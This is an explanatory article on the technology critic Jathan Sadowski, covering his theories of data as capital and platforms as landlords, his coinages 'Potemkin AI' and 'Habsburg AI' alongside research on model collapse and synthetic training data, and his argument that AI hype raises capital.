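# Jathan Sadowski's critique of AI hype and existential-risk discourse

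## Sadowski's career and his theory of digital capitalism

Jathan Sadowski is a technology scholar at Monash University in Melbourne, Australia, and a critic of the AI industry. He works in political economy, the study of how ownership, profit, labour and state power shape what a society produces and who benefits, so when he writes about an AI system he asks who owns it, who profits from it and whose labour it relies on. He coined "Potemkin AI" for systems that firms present as automated although hidden workers do much of the work, and "Habsburg AI" for a model trained so heavily on other models' output that its flaws become exaggerated. He developed most of the theory behind his judgments on AI between 2015 and 2020, before the current boom, when he wrote more about smart cities, household gadgets and rented software than about chatbots.

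Sadowski grew up in Mississippi and South Dakota and was the first in his family to go to college. His father was a shipyard electrician and his stepfather a carpenter and mason, he told Justin Hendrix in *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism* (2025), an interview for the website Tech Policy Press. He received a doctorate in the Human and Social Dimensions of Science and Technology from Arizona State University in August 2016, and CSPO, a science-policy centre there, lists smart cities as his dissertation topic. He continued to study smart cities as a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Sydney, then joined Monash University's Emerging Technologies Research Lab as a research fellow. Monash now lists him as a Senior Lecturer and a Future Fellow of the Australian Research Council, the national research funder. MIT Press published his first book, *Too Smart*, in 2020, and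 the University of California Press published *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, which makes his case for Luddism, in 2025. Three journals that had published his work on data, platforms and smart cities each gave him a most-cited-article prize in 2022.

He also co-hosts *This Machine Kills*, a weekly podcast on technology and political economy, with the writer Edward Ongweso Jr. The first episode, which the show's Play Podcasts page dates to 8 August 2020, dealt with the ties between tech companies and police departments. The show's Podfriend page listed 483 episodes by June 2026 and includes the hosts' description of it as "Agitprop against innovation and capital". The hosts talk for effect, and the episode notes rarely separate the two men's views, so a signed article or an interview is better evidence of what Sadowski thinks.

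### Data as capital

In *When data is capital* (2019), Sadowski argues that most writing on the data economy, which treats data as a commodity that firms gather to sell, misses why they gather it. He borrows the distinction between a commodity and capital from Karl Marx, who set it out as two circuits of exchange.

In the circuit of consumption, C–M–C, a person sells one commodity (C) for money (M) and spends the money on another. For example, a worker sells labour and buys coffee. The circuit ends there because the worker's aim was to get the coffee. In the circuit of capital, M–C–M′, an investor buys a commodity in order to sell it for more money, M′, and then reinvests M′ in the same way. This circuit has no built-in end. Money stops being capital when its owner spends it on something to consume. On this view, whether something is capital depends on what people do with it. The same lorryload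 of timber is part of a circuit of capital for the dealer who sells it and a commodity for the family who buys it to build a shed.

Sadowski also borrows the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that capital need not be money. For Bourdieu, a university degree and useful friends count as capital because people can build them up and, under certain conditions, turn them into income. Sadowski argues that data is similar. It consists of digital records that machines can process and firms can pool and move around, and it can sometimes be converted into money. He uses Marx to explain why firms never stop collecting data, and Bourdieu to explain how they can keep collecting it without selling it.

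Any theory of this kind must explain why a firm would pay to collect data it has no present use for. Sadowski notes that until recently companies deleted data or never gathered it, because storage looked like a poor investment. Now they gather all they can. He argues that a firm cares little about any single record as long as records keep coming in, just as Marx's capitalist cares little about the profit on any single transaction as long as profit-making continues. He quotes Andrew Ng, an AI researcher who had held senior posts at Google and Baidu, telling a Stanford audience in 2017 that large companies sometimes launch products for the data rather than the revenue.

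Sadowski uses the smart refrigerator as a household example. It records which brands its owners like and what they eat and when, and its maker can use the record to send advertisements or order replacements. In 2017 the American manufacturer Whirlpool asked the US government for tariffs against LG and Samsung, which were selling smart appliances cheaply. Sadowski, following *The New Yorker*, interprets the low prices as a bet on the value of the data. That may be right, though competition for market share would also produce low prices.

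A more ordinary explanation fits much of this evidence about as well. Storage became cheap, some data turned out to be very valuable, and nobody could tell in advance which, so firms kept everything. Ng's remark is consistent with this, since he went on to explain that the companies do use the data later, to make money through a different product. One would also expect firms that compare cost with likely return to shift from deleting data to hoarding it. The two accounts differ only when the data no longer looks likely to repay its cost. A firm that keeps data as a bet will then stop, while a firm caught in a cycle of accumulation will carry on. Sadowski writes that the conditions for turning data into money may never arrive and that this does not halt the cycle, but he gives no case of a firm that went on collecting after concluding that the data would never make money. His account is probably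 best read as a description of a habit across whole industries, and it is persuasive as such.

Sadowski makes a separate, moral argument about how firms get the data. He calls it extraction when they take data from people without meaningful consent and fair compensation. His case on consent is strong, because clicking "agree" is usually closer to acquiescence. Users cannot negotiate the typical licence agreement and have to accept it to get the service. He also cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies a person meets in a year would take 76 eight-hour days.

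He admits that compensation is harder. He proposes comparing what people receive for their data with what firms earn from it. Data brokers, companies that compile and sell dossiers on individuals, had estimated revenues of $200 billion a year, and most of the people in the dossiers got nothing. But he also grants that the value of data rises faster than its quantity, so one person's records are worth little while a million people's are worth a great deal. This weakens the comparison. If one more person's data adds almost nothing to the pool's value, a tiny payment might be a fair price for that person's share, and the unfairness would lie in who controls the pool.

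### Platforms as landlords

In his next major article, Sadowski turned to control of the pool, which is a question about property. *The Internet of Landlords* (Sadowski, 2020) argues that digital platforms are rentiers, owners who earn income by charging for access to an asset, as a landlord does. He starts from the classical theory of land, in which landlords create no value but own something that other people need in order to work or live, and rent transfers part of those people's wages and profits to the landlord. He argues that firms selling "X-as-a-service" are in the same position because they put themselves between people and something those people want to do, and charge for access.

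Sadowski prefers to compare a platform's owner to the owner of a shopping mall, who builds and maintains the place, lets other people do business in it, and takes a cut of every transaction. The platform's owner also gets a record of every visitor. Rent theorists call the gain from improving a property "differential rent" and the gain from a monopoly that the owner has created "absolute rent". In his account, platforms collect differential rent and aim for absolute rent. He thinks the largest platforms already collect absolute rent, and gives Amazon Web Services as an example. So many businesses and government agencies depend on its rented servers that a failure there takes down much of the internet.

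Sadowski names three mechanisms by which platforms do this:

- *Data extraction* means taking rent in data as well as in money.
- *Digital enclosure* means fencing things off with software licences. The buyer owns the physical object, but the maker keeps the software inside it, and with the software the power to monitor the object, restrict its use or block repairs.
- *Capital convergence* means that money invested in platforms and money invested in land and buildings flow together and reinforce each other.

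His best-known example is the John Deere tractor. A farmer who pays $100,000 for one still only rents the software that runs it, so the company can charge for authorising repairs and collect data on the farmer's work. The tractor illustrates extraction and enclosure well but does not involve real estate. A rented flat, a composite of examples from his two articles, illustrates the whole sequence.

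Suppose an investment firm owns the flat and several thousand others. It uses a property-management platform to collect rent and handle repairs, and the platform records when the tenant pays and what breaks. The smart refrigerator in the kitchen records what the tenant eats. Extraction here means that one owner collects rent from the tenant in money and at least two more collect it in data. The manufacturer owns the refrigerator's software, so neither the tenant nor the firm may alter it. To illustrate this enclosure, Sadowski imagines a person who buys a house and learns, on trying to repair the kitchen, that the previous landlord still owns that room and has been watching how the new owner uses it.

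Convergence also involves the investment firm's own backers. Such firms sell securities backed by the rent from scattered homes, so they need thousands of tenants to pay on time. Venture capital funds the software that makes this possible. The geographer Desiree Fields, whose work Sadowski uses here, calls the result the automated landlord. A local landlord might let a tenant pay two weeks late, but a system built to keep income flowing to capital markets leaves little room for that. Sadowski was later an investigator on an Australian study of "data hunger" in rental housing, which Monash University dates to 2024 and 2025.

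Convergence is the least general of the three. Extraction and enclosure could apply to any device with a chip, but nearly all of Sadowski's evidence for convergence comes from the property business. Convergence also describes an alliance between investors more than a way of charging rent.

### Do rentiers build data centres?

Evgeny Morozov's essay *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022) argues against the fashion for describing the digital economy as a new feudalism. In it he asks whether companies such as Google and Amazon are capitalists or rentiers. Landlords in the classical theory produce nothing, whereas these companies invest heavily and make things that people use, as capitalists do. He objects that calling them rent collectors hides this. Sadowski agrees with Morozov about feudalism. He had rejected the comparison in 2020, and had listed an earlier piece by Morozov among the works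 that made it.

Sadowski had already answered the objection about rent before Morozov wrote. He says that rent is not platforms' only income, and cites the geographer Brett Christophers for the point that rent is typically only part of what a rentier earns. Sadowski's mall owner is also an investor. The kind of differential rent he has in mind comes from money put into the property, so his theory would lead one to expect heavy spending.

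The answer works, but it weakens his concept of rent. If the return on an owner's own investment can count as rent, a carmaker's return on its assembly line begins to look like rent too, and the word no longer distinguishes one kind of income from another. It would stay useful if it meant only monopoly income, which is what a firm gets because customers cannot leave, beyond what it would earn by supplying the service in competition with others. A customer of Amazon Web Services pays for machines, electricity and upkeep, and perhaps also pays extra because moving elsewhere is difficult. Only that extra is rent in the sense that supports the charge of parasitism, and Sadowski does not measure it. He reports that technology and consumer-services companies went from 16 per cent of the market value of the world's twenty largest companies in 2009 to 56 per cent in 2018, but this growth does not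 establish that their income is rent, because productive companies can also become big.

The AI boom has made the objection more pressing. In his interview with Hendrix, Sadowski cited a Goldman Sachs figure of nearly a trillion dollars of investment in AI infrastructure over a few years. Unlike land, servers wear out and become obsolete, so whoever rents them out has to keep buying more. That looks much more like the behaviour of Morozov's capitalist than of a landlord. The rent thesis is most convincing where the customer has already paid for the object and the maker keeps charging for permission to use or repair it. The tractor is such a case, and by the time of that interview the US Federal Trade Commission had sued John Deere over farmers' right to repair their machines. Birch (2021) places Sadowski's article in a growing literature on how firms construct rents, of which the tractor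 licence is a good example.

### Control as well as profit

Rent explains how a firm can make money from a connected object, but not why a police department would want one. *Too Smart* is about the pursuit of both power and profit, and power matters here because many organisations that collect data never sell anything.

The examples in *Too Smart* often show both motives in the same device. Sadowski describes an Amazon shop with no checkout. Amazon charges the customer's account automatically, and in exchange hundreds of small cameras track where customers browse, how long they linger and what they put back on the shelf. The shop sells groceries and also lets Amazon study customers, who can't observe Amazon as closely. The 2019 article has a starker case, a wristband that Amazon patented to track warehouse workers' hands and nudge them when they work inefficiently. The wristband gives Amazon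 closer control over workers without selling anything. Sadowski adds that data makes control easier and control systems in turn generate more data.

Sadowski came to this theme through cities. *The spectrum of control*, a 2015 paper he wrote with the legal scholar Frank Pasquale, draws on the philosopher Gilles Deleuze to argue that a city full of networked sensors leaves its residents little escape from surveillance. Its cases are biometric monitoring and automated policing. In *Selling Smartness* (2019), Sadowski and Bendor ask how companies persuade cities to buy such systems. They read a decade of material from IBM and Cisco and found a recurring story in which technology rescues cities from crisis. The story tied varied projects together and helped to sell them, but it also crowded out other ideas of what a smart city might be. On the podcast in 2020, Sadowski and Ongweso extended the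 argument by describing a sequence in which tech companies first oversee city government, then operate services, and finally own city space.

With the philosopher Evan Selinger, Sadowski also drew up a taxonomy of technocracy, or rule by people who claim authority based on their technical expertise. He takes up the same concern in his second book, *The Mechanic and the Luddite*. According to Zorman's (2025) review, the book criticizes the assumption that social and moral progress are secondary and must wait until technology has advanced far enough.

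Since 2022, Sadowski has mainly studied insurance, a business that combines profit and control. Insurers make money by judging what people are likely to do, and a steady supply of data lets them reward some conduct and penalise other conduct. Sadowski is an associate investigator at ADM+S, the Australian research centre on automated decision-making. A three-year fellowship that began in 2022 let him study the market for insurance technology and what ADM+S calls the regime of actuarial governance. His current project, which runs from 2026 to 2029, examines how insurers and the firms that model disasters for them produce knowledge of climate risk, and what this means for local governments and vulnerable communities.

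### The quarrel with Zuboff

Much of this overlaps with the work of Shoshana Zuboff, the emerita Harvard Business School professor whose book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) made the commercial capture of personal data a mainstream worry. Sadowski's *When data is capital* quotes her at length, and with approval, on how the drive to accumulate shapes the design of technology. But he disagrees with her claim that surveillance capitalism is a "rogue mutation" of capitalism. *The Internet of Landlords* argues that the platform model is an outgrowth of capitalism, not an aberration. In 2025 he told Hendrix that her thesis rests on the idea that capitalism corrupted the technology companies, when the two "have always been intertwined". The podcast was ruder about her in its fourth episode, from August 2020, titled "Zuboff is a PSYOP". The episode notes accuse her of making surveillance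 a scapegoat so that the rest of consumer capitalism can carry on.

The version of Zuboff's argument that Sadowski gave Hendrix is not quite fair. Zuboff (2019), in *Surveillance Capitalism and the Challenge of Collective Action*, insists that economics comes before technology and writes that capitalism has long hidden inside technology as in a Trojan horse. She does not picture innocent engineers led astray by money. She argues that one form of capitalism broke away from the others and that, because people made it, democracies can constrain or even outlaw it. She and Sadowski disagree instead over whether there is a healthier capitalism to go back to.

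In practice, Sadowski and Zuboff overlap more than the podcast title suggests. Sadowski's 2019 proposals included legal limits on what data companies may collect and how much they may hold, which Zuboff could support. The difference would show after such laws had passed. If a government banned the trade in behavioural data and every firm complied, Zuboff would have most of what she asked for, but the farmer would still need John Deere's permission to fix the tractor.

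## Hidden human labour and models trained on AI output

Sadowski's theory of digital capitalism is mostly about who owns a system and who collects the income from it, while his two best-known phrases, "Potemkin AI" and "Habsburg AI", are about the people a system depends on.

### Potemkin AI

*Potemkin AI*, an essay Sadowski published in the online magazine Real Life in August 2018, opens with the Mechanical Turk, a chess-playing machine that the Hungarian inventor Wolfgang von Kempelen unveiled in 1770. A carved figure in a turban sat behind a wooden cabinet and played opponents including Napoleon. Before each exhibition, Kempelen opened the cabinet to show the audience gears and levers. A chess master hid behind them and moved the pieces with magnets. Sadowski takes the phrase "Potemkin AI" from the Russian minister who built fake villages to impress Catherine II.

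Sadowski's modern examples include Facebook's assistant M, which relied on people until the company closed it in 2018, and email services whose staff read customers' private messages to do what the software supposedly did. He also cites SpinVox, a voicemail-to-text company that was accused of using people to do the transcribing.

Sadowski distinguishes his critique of Potemkin AI from the more familiar complaint that AI is a black box, a system whose inputs and outputs are visible but whose workings are not. Firms can hide those workings with jargon or trade-secret law. A bank has a black box if it refuses to explain its credit scores, and Potemkin AI if it says software produces the scores when clerks work them out. Kempelen's machine was closer to Potemkin AI, because he opened it and gave a false explanation of how it worked.

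Sadowski names two motives for the deception, profit and power, and gives a main example of each. His example for profit is Mechanical Turk, an online labour marketplace that Amazon launched in 2005, according to Cabinet's *Inside the Mechanical Turk*. Employers post small tasks such as tagging pictures, and he cites a study that put the median wage at around $2 an hour. Many of the companies that use it hope software will eventually do these tasks, and the cheap labour gives them time while investors wait. Following the digital-labour scholar Lilly Irani, he argues that the interface lets employers command people as though running a program, which makes the workers easy to forget.

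Amazon's Mechanical Turk is an awkward example by Sadowski's own distinction between hiding how a system works and deceiving people about it. Amazon named the service after the chess-playing hoax and tells its customers that people do the work, and Sadowski concedes that it doesn't seem to intend to deceive. The platform hides its workers, which makes it closer to a black box. Any deception comes later, when a company that bought the work tells its own customers that AI did it.

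Sadowski's example of power is street surveillance in China. Cameras at some crossings could identify jaywalkers, show their details on a screen and text them a fine. Sadowski doubts how automatic this was. He quotes a *New York Times* report that teams of people were still sorting through photos and data by hand, while the authorities campaigned to persuade the public that the high-tech system already existed. He compares the effect to a panopticon, a prison where inmates never know whether a guard is watching, so they behave as if one always is. People will be more careful if they think a tireless machine is watching them than if they think a person is, so the claim to have AI can control people even when it is false. This case fits the concept much better than Amazon's, although a single newspaper report cannot establish how far anyone's behaviour changed.

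Near the end, Sadowski writes that the problem is the hype around AI and the aims that drive its development, not necessarily AI itself "or that AI doesn't work". He praises researchers who build useful things without overpromising, but denies that Potemkin AI is the work of a few bad actors. A less careful episode description for his podcast, on Play Podcasts, calls much so-called AI "just a spectacle, a simulation" and uses "Potemkin AI" interchangeably with "fauxtomation". Pioneer Works' *The New Mechanical Turks* recounts that the writer Astra Taylor coined that word, also in 2018, for hiding human labour so that machines look smarter than they are.

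### Nate and Builder.ai

Nate, a shopping app that promised to buy goods from any online shop with a single tap, is probably the closest match to Sadowski's definition since 2018. In April 2025 the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York announced fraud charges against Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. According to the indictment, Saniger told investors that the app completed purchases without human intervention, apart from a few "edge cases". Prosecutors allege that the automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre entered the orders by hand. They say he raised more than $40 million partly on these claims.

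If the allegations are true, Nate also fits Sadowski's idea that hidden workers keep a product running while the company tries to develop the technology. The company had acquired AI technology and hired data scientists to improve it, and contractors did the work the software could not yet do. The case also suggests that secrecy about how a system works can keep a Potemkin AI from being exposed. Prosecutors say that Saniger restricted access to the automation figures and told people they were a trade secret.

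Builder.ai, a Microsoft-backed software company, is not an example of hidden human labour, although news outlets reported when it went bankrupt in 2025 that its AI had really been 700 engineers in India. Gergely Orosz, who writes the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, had repeated the story and corrected it in *The Pulse #137* (2025). His account, *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"*, draws on conversations with engineers who had worked there. About 15 of the company's engineers built a code generator that ran on GPT and Claude, two commercial language models. The company also employed between 500 and 1,000 outsourced developers in several countries, but it sold their work openly as a development service. The *Financial Times* traced the viral claim to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast.

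The former engineers' account calls for some caution because they had reputations to protect, but it makes practical sense. By 2024 a language model wrote code faster and more cheaply than a hidden team could, so anyone the company had ordered to impersonate an AI would have used one. The serious allegation against Builder.ai concerns its 2024 revenue, which the company first put at $220 million and then cut to about $55 million.

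The false story probably spread so easily because hidden workers had become a familiar explanation for disappointing AI products. Sadowski's concept is useful for asking who does the work in a particular case, but it is not enough to answer the question.

### Fakery and dependence

People use the idea of Potemkin AI to make three different claims: that a firm has faked a particular product, that a working product needs people to train or supervise it, and that AI in general is a façade. Evidence for one claim is often weak evidence for the others.

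Some companies have continued to pass off human labour as AI. Prosecutors allege that Nate was using contractors this way as late as 2021. Better models make this kind of fraud less necessary, because a seller who once needed a call centre can now often rent a model that does the job. Dishonest sellers will probably lie instead about how reliable a product is or how well it sells.

The claim that AI depends on human labour also holds up, and it applies to far more systems. Scientific American describes labelling training data as a typical job for Mechanical Turk workers. A driverless taxi may drive itself for nearly the whole trip but need a remote operator's help at a blocked road. Whether it counts as Potemkin AI depends on what the company tells passengers and investors, and Sadowski's essay blurs this by including remote driving in a list of deceptions. How the company treats and pays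 the operator matters even if the company has been honest.

As part of his 2018 argument about labour, Sadowski wrote that even dull clickwork was still too advanced for machines, but models now do a good deal of it. *It's All Training* (2026), a study by the AI company PleIAs and several universities, used one model to grade the quality of millions of documents meant for training other models, the sort of task an employer would once have posted on Mechanical Turk.

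The claim that AI in general is a façade is wrong. In Orosz's thought experiment about Builder.ai, 700 developers secretly write the answers. The system could then serve only 700 customers at once, and each would wait 10 to 30 minutes for a reply. A chatbot that answers a huge number of users within seconds cannot have people typing its replies. The leading models of 2026 also write and test large programs with little help, which hidden clickwork cannot explain.

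Sadowski never quite made the façade claim in his signed essay, and his argument about power doesn't depend on it. He called Potemkin AI a "placeholder" that gets the public used to an application before the technology works. If he is right, the Chinese system becomes more worrying once its face recognition works.

### Habsburg AI

Sadowski coined his other phrase, "Habsburg AI", on the podcast and announced it in a tweet in February 2023. The blog post *'Habsburg AI'* on Making Science Public reproduces the tweet. He wrote that a system trained too heavily on the output of other generative AI becomes "an inbred mutant, likely with exaggerated, grotesque features". The phrase refers to the Spanish Habsburgs, who married nieces and cousins for generations to keep their territory together. They are remembered for their jutting jaws, and their line died out in 1700.

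Sadowski adds in the tweet that Habsburg AI "joins the lineage of Potemkin AI" but does not explain how. The likeliest link is that both phrases describe systems that depend on people more than their owners admit. Nate allegedly hid the people who did its work, and a Habsburg model's deterioration would show how much it had needed text written by people.

In 2024 Sadowski told the news agency AFP that the term had "aged very well". The AFP story, *Inbred, gibberish or just MAD?*, carried by The Guardian Nigeria, appeared soon after *Nature* published a study that seemed to support him. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues gave the name "model collapse" to the decline that can follow when each generation of models learns from the previous one's output.

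Their main language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta. They first trained it further on a collection of Wikipedia text, which cut its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, from 115 to 34. Then they split the collection into blocks of 64 tokens, or word fragments, and had the model write the next 64 after each block, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained a second model on that dataset, used that model to write a dataset for a third, and continued for nine generations.

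Models trained only on the previous generation's output performed worse on real Wikipedia text, by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round of training included a random 10 per cent of the original text, performance degraded only slightly.

When models are trained on AI output, rare features disappear first because a limited sample can easily miss them. Suppose one sentence in 2,000 uses a certain dialect word, and a model writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. The chance that none of them contains the word is about 61 per cent. If none does, a successor that learned those sentences perfectly would never use the word, and no later model could recover it from the successor's output. Common words are almost never lost this way. Over many generations,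 the output narrows towards what was most typical at the start.

The study fits Sadowski's metaphor of inbreeding fairly well, though its main finding is a loss of variety, which he did not mention. Inbreeding suggests exaggerated features. Both can occur together, as when the artist Martin Disley repeatedly retrained an image model on its own output and its pictures converged on an amplified version of the model's default style.

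### What happens when the old data stays

Shumailov and colleagues' harsher result depends on discarding the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens if each generation's output joins the old data instead of replacing it. They worked out the answer exactly for linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy examples. Let *d* be the number of input variables, *T* the number of examples that each generation adds, and σ² the variance of the noise. The first model, which learns from real data, has an expected error of

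C = σ²d / (T − d − 1).

If new data replaces old, earlier work had shown that the error at generation *n* is C × *n*. Every generation adds a fresh dose of noise, and nothing dilutes it. If the data accumulates, the error is

C × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²).

The newest batch at generation *i* makes up 1/*i* of the training set, so its noise shifts the fitted line by only 1/*i* as much. The error measure squares that shift, so the terms in brackets are 1/*i*², and their sum never exceeds π²/6, about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered an intermediate case, in which the dataset grows at the same rate but contains only the latest model's output. The terms are then 1/*i*, and their sum has no upper limit.

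| Generation | Old data replaced | Larger dataset, all from the latest model | Old data kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.28 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

The figures are multiples of the first model's error. At ten generations, discarding the old data produces an error about six and a half times as large as keeping the data does.

The team saw the same pattern in small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Each generation got worse when generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but error stayed level or fell slightly when they were added to the earlier ones. However, an image model trained on human faces got slowly worse even with accumulated data, and stopped producing details such as glasses.

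The 1.64 limit also assumes that the noise at each generation is independent, so that errors in different directions partly cancel. Sadowski's inbred mutant has the same fault in every generation. In the linear model, a constant bias would accumulate as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, a sum that grows slowly but without limit. Keeping the old data would slow this growth but not cap it.

In *Model Collapse Won't Happen*, Gwern (2022) answered the worry that models trained on AI output will repeat its faults, months before Sadowski coined his phrase. Gwern argues that if an error is regular enough for a critic to notice, a model can learn it as a style, much as an image model can learn that melting watches belong to Dalí without drawing every watch that way. People also choose which outputs to post, and it is easier to recognise a good picture than to make one, so the AI output that reaches the web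 is better than the average output. This selection argument is the stronger of the two, because a model can treat errors as a style only if something in the data distinguishes AI output from human work, and bland AI prose is seldom labelled.

Part of the scientific dispute is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions. In one experiment, an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. One team called this collapse because the error had risen, while another disagreed because it had stopped rising. Schaeffer, who was also a lead author of the accumulation study, thinks the catastrophic forecasts rest on unrealistic assumptions, above all that developers delete their old data. But his team considers the loss of rare cases a real threat. Other theorists are more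 concerned about mixing synthetic and real data. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes a result known as strong model collapse, in which even a small share of synthetic data leaves some error that more data cannot remove.

### Synthetic data in practice

Sadowski asked AFP how much synthetic data is too much. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) came close to answering this in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. They trained more than 1,000 language models, with up to 3 billion parameters each, on different mixtures of web text and machine-written text. With larger datasets, models trained on one-third machine-rephrased web pages and two-thirds natural text reached the same accuracy 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The best share of rephrased text was about 30 per cent, and training on rephrased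 text alone gave no speed-up. Training only on new "textbooks" that a model had written from a few keywords gave clearly worse results, and mixtures that included them showed patterns that model-collapse theory predicts. The study covers only one round of training on synthetic data, so it doesn't show what happens after several.

Developers have since gone well beyond that share. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) states that the company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text and code for Arcee's Trinity Large model, most of it rephrased from the web. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training most of its models on 22 trillion tokens and reports that about 10 trillion of the training tokens were synthetic. It also warns that synthetic data at this scale "easily collapses into a few repetitive patterns", and treats diversity as the main constraint on designing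 such data. The largest AI companies mostly keep their training data secret, but *It's All Training* reports that many of them now build their own synthetic datasets.

That study is the hardest case for the metaphor, because its models learned only from synthetic text and Sadowski's description, taken literally, implies that they would be mutants. The team generated almost 80 billion tokens, mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. With equal computing power, a model trained on this material beat two otherwise identical models, one trained on Wikipedia itself and the other on educational documents from the web, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. The models were weaker on questions that need broad knowledge of the web, which the team attributes to its limited set of sources. Asking one large model for questions produced a narrow range of phrasings, so the researchers trained a separate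 model to vary the type, difficulty, style and language of the questions.

Habsburg AI has not come true as a forecast, since models kept improving while the synthetic share of their training data rose. Its warning about closed loops is still sound, and the people who build these datasets now design them to avoid that danger. A Hugging Face engineer told AFP in 2024 that nobody really trains on multiple rounds of synthetic data. That defence is weaker now that developers use one generation of models to write trillions of tokens for the next. Curation and fresh human sources keep the loop from closing.

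Volunteers wrote the Wikipedia articles at the core of the PleIAs dataset, and Wikipedia's community had already picked out about 50,000 of them as especially important. Shumailov and colleagues expect records of genuine human interaction to become more valuable as machine-written text fills the web, giving a "first mover advantage" to developers who collected data early. This advantage would go to the firms that, in Sadowski's account of data as capital, were already hoarding data.

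## AI hype as a means of raising capital

While Potemkin AI is a deception about a particular product, Sadowski's argument about AI hype concerns the whole industry's promises, many of them about products that nobody has built yet. He thinks these promises raise the money that keeps the industry going, and that the spending then makes the promises easier to believe.

Sadowski's best-known image for this argument comes from *AI Is Like Tinkerbell*, a January 2025 essay in the online magazine Futurism. In *Peter Pan*, the fairy Tinkerbell exists only while people believe in her, and when she starts to fade, the audience has to clap to save her. Sadowski thinks the AI boom likewise lasts only while enough people believe technology companies' promises that AI will make people more productive, then make most of them obsolete, and finally become a "cyber-god".

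### How promises turn into money

Taken together with his 2025 interview and *The Mechanic and the Luddite*, the essay supports an argument in four steps:

1. Investors put money into AI well ahead of demand, because of what it is supposed to do later.
2. The spending makes that future look inevitable, so other organisations begin to prepare for it.
3. Their preparations look like demand, which supports further promises and more investment.
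4. Usefulness and profit lag far behind, so the boom needs continued belief.

Sadowski told Hendrix that AI is "supply-driven, not demand-driven". He said that consumer demand was far too low to justify the sums involved, and that the pressure came from the companies building AI and from management consultants who warned clients about being left behind.

Sadowski thinks investors fund AI because they hope for a "perpetual value machine", which would produce unlimited value without workers who want wages and time off. He calls the quest quixotic because, in Marx's theory, only labour creates new value, and a machine only passes on its own cost. The first firm to replace its workers can still profit by undercutting its rivals, but once they buy the same machine, the price falls and the extra profit disappears. Kevin Crane, who reviewed Sadowski's book for the socialist website Counterfire,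 concludes that if labour became worthless, capital would too. Most economists reject this theory of value, but the argument about hype doesn't depend on it, because ordinary competition could also pass the gains from AI to customers and leave investors with little.

Sadowski's book is especially hard on venture capitalists. According to Forelle's (2026) review, *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, Sadowski argues that they present themselves as the only route to progress and answer to nobody when they fail to deliver it. Forelle mostly admires the book but faults it for broad generalisations. Crane adds that since the pandemic venture capitalists have invested heavily in the metaverse, cryptocurrencies and digital collectibles, and now in AI. This record is a reason to distrust the investors' judgment, but it is weak evidence about AI, since the same people can back a bad technology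 and then a good one.

Sadowski borrows the phrase "the business of expectations" from sociology to explain the step from spending to inevitability. An essay for the Society for Social Studies of Science (4S) notes that researchers have studied for over 20 years how excitement about an innovation attracts resources and new participants. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes one way hype does this, which is by creating the illusion that an opportunity is about to close, so people act before they have had time to check.

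Suppose an insurer's directors hear that their rivals will soon handle claims with AI. They sign a three-year contract, stop training junior claims staff and rewrite the company's procedures around the software. The seller shows the contract to investors as proof of demand. By the third year the insurer can't easily go back, even if the software is no better than the staff were. Sadowski told Hendrix that workers should make the business case against a tool before it becomes standard practice, because it is much harder to refuse afterwards.

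Promises of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do the full range of human cognitive work, suit this process particularly well because they are so vague that they are difficult to break. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* describes AGI as the supposed next big step for language models, with little proof of how large a step it would be.

### What belief can and cannot do

Saying that AI "works" can mean that a model does a task, that a product saves its user more than it costs, or that an investment makes money. Believing that a model can do a task doesn't make it able to, but belief can raise a share price directly, because a share sells for whatever the next buyer will pay. Belief can also change what institutions do. A hospital that believes software can read scans may stop hiring radiologists, and the jobs disappear whether or not the software is any good.

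The writer Cory Doctorow, a critic of the industry with views close to Sadowski's, argues in *AI solipsists and AI cynics* (2026) that a person can think AI is a good investment without thinking that it works. In his account, companies that dominate their markets can replace workers with worse software because their customers have nowhere else to go. This account fits Sadowski's theory of platforms as landlords better than the Tinkerbell comparison does.

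Belief also can't keep a price high indefinitely. Spectre's *Toward AI Realism* argues that economic outcomes follow a logic "distinct from the whims of human psychology". A data centre's owner has to pay for electricity and repay loans whatever investors believe.

The comparison with a fairy leaves out an indirect way that belief can improve AI. Enthusiastic investors pay for chips and researchers, which produce better models. Sadowski partly accepts this, since he told Hendrix that acting as if the future had arrived gives the technology time "to actually work". But then some promises will come true because people believed them. A critic who wants to call such a promise hype in advance has to judge the engineering, and a theory of how investors behave doesn't help much with that.

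### The podcast's running commentary

On *This Machine Kills*, the hosts have applied the argument to the news since early 2025. The episode notes give both hosts' views, not only Sadowski's, but readers can use them to check how well the argument has held up.

The episode of 3 February 2025 covered DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose new language model had just shaken the stock markets. The episode notes on Moon FM, a podcast site, describe the model as a challenge to "the fundamental economics of the AI industry", but express doubt that it solved any of AI's real problems. If a newcomer can build a competitive model cheaply, huge data centres protect an established company less than its investors had assumed. Yet the spending continued, and Doctorow puts the total at over $1.4 trillion by July 2026, most of it from the previous year. Investors either ignored a warning or judged correctly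 that cheaper AI would find more buyers.

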